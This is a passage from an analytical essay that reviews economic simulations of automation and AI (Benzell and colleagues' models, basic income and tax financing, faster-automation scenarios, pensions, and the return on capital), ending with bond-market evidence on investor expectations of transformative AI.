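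GDP includes the additional output but not the lost leisure. Lifetime welfare includes both, and it falls by 11 to 20 percent for young low-skilled Indians and by 1 to 3 percent for the middle-skilled, while the high-skilled gain 10 to 20 percent. The technology never becomes worthwhile without the mandate, so firms return to their 2017 methods as soon as the government lifts it. Starting the mandate before 2067 is worse because the world return is higher earlier and capital costs more, and India's GDP falls below the baseline in some years.

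Benzell and colleagues note that the policy could still attract support from politically influential high earners and from officials who want more industrial power for national security. A government that judged the policy by GDP alone would consider it a success.

### A basic income for the US

The second policy is for regions that adopt automation. Benzell and colleagues looked for the smallest universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every adult, that would leave no American worse off than in the no-automation scenario. The payment is about $250 a month in 2025 and $650 in 2050, in 2017 dollars, and is added to existing benefits. It costs 1.9 percent of US GDP in 2025, 5.1 percent in 2050 and 3.9 percent in 2100.

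The government borrows the money for the first 20 years because an immediate tax would cost people close to retirement more than they gain from automation. US government debt rises from 106 to 151 percent of GDP before it stabilises, and the low return on capital makes this debt affordable. With 30 years of borrowing, debt would reach 214 percent of GDP, and later taxes would have to be another 1 to 1.5 points higher.

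An additional income tax pays for the programme from 2037. It raises the income tax rate of high-skilled workers by 10 to 14 percentage points, to between 49 and 53 percent, and that of middle-skilled workers by 3.5 to 5 points, to between 26 and 28 percent. High-skilled workers cannot pay for the programme alone. They receive 26.4 percent of output in 2050, so a programme costing 5.1 percent of GDP would take 19 percent of their pay, even if they worked as much as before.

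The higher taxes discourage work and saving. US output is 2.3 percent lower in 2050 than in the baseline and 2.5 percent lower in 2100. This offsets almost half of the gain from automation, but output in 2050 is still about 2.7 percent higher than with no automation.

Low-skilled Americans born after 1990 are almost exactly as well off as they would have been without automation. Those born before 1980 gain 2 to 5 percent, since they receive the same payment but lose less in wages. The gain for high-skilled workers born in 2050 shrinks from 24.2 to 4.5 percent. In *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, Ye and Benzell estimate that high-skilled workers keep a gain of 3 to 15 percent. On these numbers, the policy is a Pareto improvement over no automation, but only within the US. It doesn't help Mexican workers, whose wages fall as capital leaves.

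Taxing capital or companies instead fails in the model, because the falling return leaves less capital income to tax and higher rates drive investment to other countries, which reduces that income further. A corporate tax would need a rate of nearly 100 percent to raise 5 percent of GDP. A tax on capital income would need a rate above 40 percent and would severely reduce the US capital stock. In the companion paper of 2015, a tax of about 70 percent on capital income left every generation better off, but that paper modeled a closed economy, where capital could not move abroad. A consumption tax could work combined with borrowing, but low-skilled people would pay part of it, so the basic income would have to be larger and would cost an extra 1.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP.

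The plan also has the government pay out first and tax later, which it can do in a world with abundant savings. The 2015 advice was the reverse, which suited an economy short of capital.

The weakest point is probably the tax on high earners. Migration in the model does not respond to taxes, so a high-skilled American facing a 50 percent income tax rate can work less but cannot leave the country. If some did leave, or moved their income abroad, those who stayed would have to pay more, and the high-skilled born in 2050 are only about 4.5 percent better off than they would be without automation.

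## 2024 to 2026: the model rerun with much faster automation

The 2021 baseline assumes that automation continues at roughly the pace of recent decades. Simulations of a much faster pace appear in the 2021 paper itself, a white paper of March 2024 and a paper on population of August 2026. In all three, US output in 2050 is far higher than it would otherwise be. The world return on capital also rises, which changes the outlook for regions that are slow to adopt automation.

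### 2021: two, five and ten times the pace

Benzell and colleagues first ran the model with labour's share of US output falling by 8.5, 21.3 or 42.5 percent by 2050, instead of the baseline's 4.25 percent. The output gains below are relative to no automation.

| Pace of automation | US capital share, 2050 | US output, 2050 | World return, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.9% | +5.1% | 3.2% |
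| Twice the baseline | 39.7% | +11.9% | 3.7% |
| Five times | 48.1% | +37.3% | 5.7% |
| Ten times | 62.1% | +115.3% | 8.7% |

Automation at ten times the pace raises output by more than twenty times as much, because a higher capital share draws more capital into the US, and each further rise in the share adds more to output when there is more capital. Even at five times the pace, the return on capital stays below its 2017 level of 6.0 percent, because ageing and Asian saving still supply so much capital.

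In the fastest run, the average American worker born in 2020 gains 42 percent in lifetime welfare, compared with a loss of 8 percent in the baseline. This reversal depends on how the fast runs treat the three skill groups, which the 2021 paper describes inconsistently. In its description of the runs, the groups' shares move relative to one another as in the baseline, but its conclusion calls the faster technologies "not skill biased". According to a footnote that probably settles the matter, Benzell and colleagues did not speed up the shift between skill groups because low-skilled wages in some regions would then have fallen almost to zero and made the model unstable. Most likely, low-skilled workers lose as much ground to high-skilled workers as in the baseline, but no more, which is how the fast scenarios of 2026 work.

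### 2024: the gains depend on whom AI replaces

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), Benzell and Ye raised the US capital share to 60 percent by 2060 and compared the result with business as usual, in which automation continues at the baseline pace. US output in 2050 is 71 percent higher than under business as usual according to the white paper's summary, and 75 percent higher according to its body. World output that year is almost the same in both scenarios.

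At first, capital is too scarce for everyone to gain from automation. Firms in the adopting regions demand more capital, while people who foresee a richer future save less. The world's capital stock therefore grows more slowly than under business as usual until about 2050. China, where labour is cheap and capital is expensive, does not adopt automation until 2046.

Within the US, the gains are fairly even in percentage terms. Among Americans born in 2020, lifetime welfare rises by 49 percent for the low-skilled and 70 percent for the high-skilled. Between 2022 and 2060, average yearly pay rises by $10,000 for low-skilled workers and $350,000 for high-skilled workers. Much of that difference arises because high-skilled workers in the model earn about 18 times as much to begin with.

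The result reverses if AI also favours the high-skilled, for instance because it cannot do the best-paid jobs. In this variant, the low-skilled share of US output falls from 22 percent to 4 percent by 2060, compared with about 16 percent under business as usual. Output would have to be four times as large to keep low-skilled wages level, but the output gain is half as big as in the main scenario because the scarcity of high-skilled workers limits growth. All low-skilled Americans born before 2060 and all middle-skilled Americans born before 2035 end up worse off than under business as usual. Whether three quarters of the population gain or lose therefore depends on an assumption about which jobs AI can do, and the model cannot be used to test that assumption.

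A more optimistic variant adds 0.7 percent a year to TFP growth in regions that adopt automation, and US output reaches three times its business-as-usual level by 2090. The main scenario assumes that each percentage-point rise in the capital share raises productivity only as much as robots did in French factories.

### A basic income and a savings scheme

Benzell and Ye also simulated a basic income of $5,000 a year (in 2022 dollars) for every American adult. They tried paying for it with a general rise in personal taxes, a higher income tax on top earners or a value-added tax. All three versions help the low-skilled considerably, leave the other two groups worse off and lower US output in 2050 by 2 to 3 percent. The low-skilled do best with the higher income tax, because they pay part of the other two taxes themselves.

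A corporate tax leaves every group worse off if the US acts alone. Benzell and Ye say this is because companies move their capital abroad and because profits are a small tax base compared with wages or consumption, each of which is about a third of GDP. The first reason follows from free movement of capital. The second is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which capital receives 60 percent of output, unless replacing worn-out machines and buildings uses up at least half of capital's share.

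Their other policy is meant to give workers a stake in capital by adding $3 trillion, or about $50,000 per young adult, to the savings of low- and middle-skilled Americans under 35 by 2030. The government pays them $500 a year and taxes their consumption, then returns the tax revenue as a lump sum so that the tax's only effect is to encourage saving. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 benefit, but US output is 0.5 percent lower in 2050 and 5 percent lower in 2100.

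In the closed economy of "Robots Are Us", extra saving by the young would have raised wages. In this model, it flows into a world market where American savings are a small part of the total, so it raises American workers' productivity only a little. Taxes must also rise to pay for the subsidy, and people with more capital income work less in middle age. Neither effect explains why the loss is ten times larger in 2100, when even the youngest savers in the scheme would be over 90.

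### 2026: a new starting point

The August 2026 paper is mainly about population, but it also includes a scenario with capital's share rising four times as fast as under business as usual and one with it rising about ten times as fast. Benzell and colleagues changed several things that affect the results:

- **Population.** The United Nations' 2024 forecast gives China 635 million people in 2100, down from 1,030 million in the forecast of 2017. It gives the US 420 million instead of 374 million, largely because it assumes more immigration.
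- **Productivity growth.** The authors now fit TFP so that output with business-as-usual automation, not output without automation, matches the long-run projections. Gradual automation is therefore part of the projected growth and no longer an addition to it.
- **A ceiling.** No region's capital share can exceed 60 percent. Japan's group starts at 49 percent and would otherwise reach about 70 percent in the tenfold scenario.
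- **The adoption rule.** The formula now lets capital and labour adjust before it compares the two technologies.

Benzell and colleagues do not report changing the computer program to fit the new formula, and India's results suggest that they may not have changed it. In the 2021 paper, forcing Indian firms to adopt raised output once capital and labour had adjusted. A rule that allows for this adjustment should therefore make adoption more attractive in India, yet India still does not adopt before 2100. The new population and TFP figures could also explain this result.

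### A richer US and a poorer Africa

This table compares the tenfold scenario with business as usual, using the 2024 population forecast in both.

| Region | Adoption: usual → tenfold | Output, 2050 | Output, 2100 | Share of world output in 2100: usual → tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2018 → 2018 | +90% | +115% | 14.4% → 25.3% |
| China | 2024 → 2042 | −17% | +39% | 14.9% → 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Not by 2100 | −20% | −23% | 3.9% → 2.4% |
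| World | | +2.0% | +22.7% | |

(The conclusion of the 2026 paper gives the US share in 2100 as 26.7 percent, which is actually the figure for 2050.)

Until mid-century, the US gain comes largely at the expense of other regions. The world return on capital is 7.4 percent in 2050, compared with 2.8 percent under business as usual, and investors move capital to the regions where it can earn that return. By 2100 the world has accumulated enough capital for total output to be much higher, though the return is still about 6 percent. The effects are much smaller in the fourfold scenario, where US output in 2050 is 18 percent higher and world output only 0.4 percent higher.

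The 90 percent gain and the 115 percent gain from 2021 are measured against different scenarios. The 2021 figure is relative to no automation, and measured against the 2021 baseline it is about 105 percent. The 2024 figure is lower partly because capital's share takes until 2060 to reach 60 percent. The results are broadly consistent, but they do not confirm one another because they all come from one model.

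Higher output doesn't always mean higher wages, even in regions that adopt. The 2026 paper tabulates wages only for business as usual, but the model's wage equation gives a rough estimate for the tenfold scenario if working hours are the same in both. In the US in 2050, labour's share is 0.404 instead of 0.634 and output is 1.90 times as large, so wages are 0.404/0.634 × 1.90, or about 1.21 times their business-as-usual level. In China, where firms adopted eight years earlier, the same calculation gives 0.400/0.594 × 0.83, or 0.56, so wages are about 44 percent lower than under business as usual. They are still about 6 percent lower in 2100, although Chinese output is then 39 percent higher.

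Benzell and colleagues conclude that very fast automation would secure American economic dominance for this century. This result depends on immigration and on the US keeping its lead in TFP, which the model takes from long-run projections. Under business as usual, ending immigration in 2025 cuts the US share of world output in 2100 from 14.4 to 9.2 percent. The authors did not simulate an end to immigration in the tenfold scenario.

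### Why a faster frontier means later adoption

The US and the group that includes Japan adopt immediately in every scenario, but most other adopters wait longer when automation technology advances faster. Western Europe, Britain and Russia all adopt in 2018 under business as usual, but in the tenfold scenario they wait until 2022, 2029 and 2034 respectively. Since 2022 has already passed, these dates are more useful for ranking the regions than for forecasting when they will adopt.

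Benzell and colleagues attribute China's delay in adopting automation to cheap labour. In 2017 a unit of effective labour there costs about a fifth of what it costs in the US, so a technology that saves labour saves little money. China adopts the technology once rising productivity has raised its wages enough.

But Chinese labour starts out equally cheap under business as usual, when China adopts 18 years earlier, so the price of capital must explain much of the difference. In a simplified version of the adoption rule that ignores taxes and depreciation, a region adopts when α · T · eK is greater than the world return r. In 2050 that return is 7.4 percent in the tenfold scenario and 2.8 percent under business as usual, so the left side has to be more than two and a half times as large in the tenfold scenario. The regions that adopt first raise the world return, and the rest then have to wait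 for TFP to grow or for savings to build up.

Western Europe probably also delays because, with the tenfold frontier, its advantage in skills matters less and the cost of capital matters more. Under business as usual it adopts immediately, helped by its many high-skilled workers, whom the frontier favours. The tenfold frontier raises the region's capital share by 23.5 percentage points by 2050 instead of 2.7, but it does not favour high-skilled workers over low-skilled ones any more strongly.

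Rules and habits could delay Europe's adoption of frontier technology for longer than the model allows, because firms in the model switch as soon as doing so is profitable. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that regulation and a rigid labour market could leave Europe paying higher interest rates because of AI growth elsewhere, without the productivity gains to offset them. In the simulations, this happens to the regions that never adopt the technology.

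### Pensions that depend on wages

Pensions in the model rise with national income per person, but much of the money for them comes from a payroll tax on wages. When labour's share falls, wages lag behind the income that sets pensions, and the tax rate has to rise. The US payroll tax reaches 37.5 percent in 2100 in the tenfold scenario, compared with 28.2 percent under business as usual and 13.6 percent in 2017. In Western Europe, China and Japan's group, it hits a ceiling of 45 percent by 2050. The ceiling is meant to keep combined taxes on labour below 100 percent, and governments that reach it have to cut pensions.

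Overall taxes still look lighter, with Americans paying 24.0 percent of their income in tax in 2050, compared with 40.4 percent under business as usual. Benzell and colleagues credit this to growth. But public spending in the model grows with national income, so growth alone should not reduce spending as a share of income. The tax measure also appears to leave out corporate tax, which would bring in far more when capital receives 60 percent of output and earns a return of over 7 percent. Some of the apparent relief may therefore reflect a shift of the tax burden to company owners.

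The authors conclude that pensions will need money from taxes on consumption or capital income. In 2021 they found that taxing capital could not pay for a basic income, partly because falling returns shrank the tax base. With very fast automation, returns are high and that problem disappears, but a country that raises the tax on its own can still lose capital to other countries. High returns also weaken the 2021 plan to borrow for the first 20 years of a basic income, which relied on low interest rates.

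### Will the return on capital fall without fast automation?

The size of the rise to 7.4 percent depends partly on how low the return would otherwise be. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) study this question for the US in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*. They add up the assets available to investors (government bonds, capital and the market value of future profits) and compare the total with what households and foreigners want to hold. Ageing raises the demand for assets, which pushes returns down. Ageing also raises spending on pensions and health care, and if the government borrows to pay for it, the extra bonds push returns up.

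Benzell and colleagues object that this work predicts a higher return in 2100, while their own model predicts a steep fall. But Auclert and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how much the US government borrows before it closes its budget gap. If debt stays near 100 percent of GDP, interest rates fall by almost one percentage point by 2100. They stay level if debt settles at about 250 percent, and rise if it settles higher or never settles. The 2021 and 2026 models hold debt constant relative to GDP, so the first case is the fair comparison. In that case, both sides predict a fall and disagree only about its size.

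The size of the fall in the return still matters, and the 2026 paper puts it at 4.3 points between 2017 and 2100 under business as usual. Benzell and colleagues are right that a model of the US alone can miss Asian saving. Auclert and colleagues hold foreign demand for American assets at its current level, and they compare long-run states without tracing the path between them. But constant debt is a generous assumption, because Auclert and colleagues estimate that stabilising US debt at any plausible level would take tax rises or spending cuts of around 12 percent of GDP. If governments borrow more instead, the return will fall less, and regions that need cheap capital to adopt automation will already have a harder time under business as usual.

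There is more agreement about the effect of AI. Auclert and colleagues find that faster productivity growth, possibly from AI, would raise interest rates. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar effect in a separate model. There, AI raises the return by increasing firms' demand for capital, while longer lives lower it by making people save more.

### What bond markets can reveal

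People in the model know what is coming, so they start spending their future gains early and the return rises before most of the new technology arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn this reasoning into a test. Investors would want to save less now if they expected AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that transformative AI was probably a long way off or that markets were badly wrong.

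Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The study behind Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas one would expect them to rise if investors believed in the tenfold scenario.

However, low bond yields may be a poor guide to whether investors expect the 7.4 percent return in Benzell and colleagues' model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI lifts growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the return on safe assets, such as government bonds, falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Benzell and colleagues' model cannot produce this split because it has a single return for all assets, and its 7.4 percent is best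 read as a return on capital.
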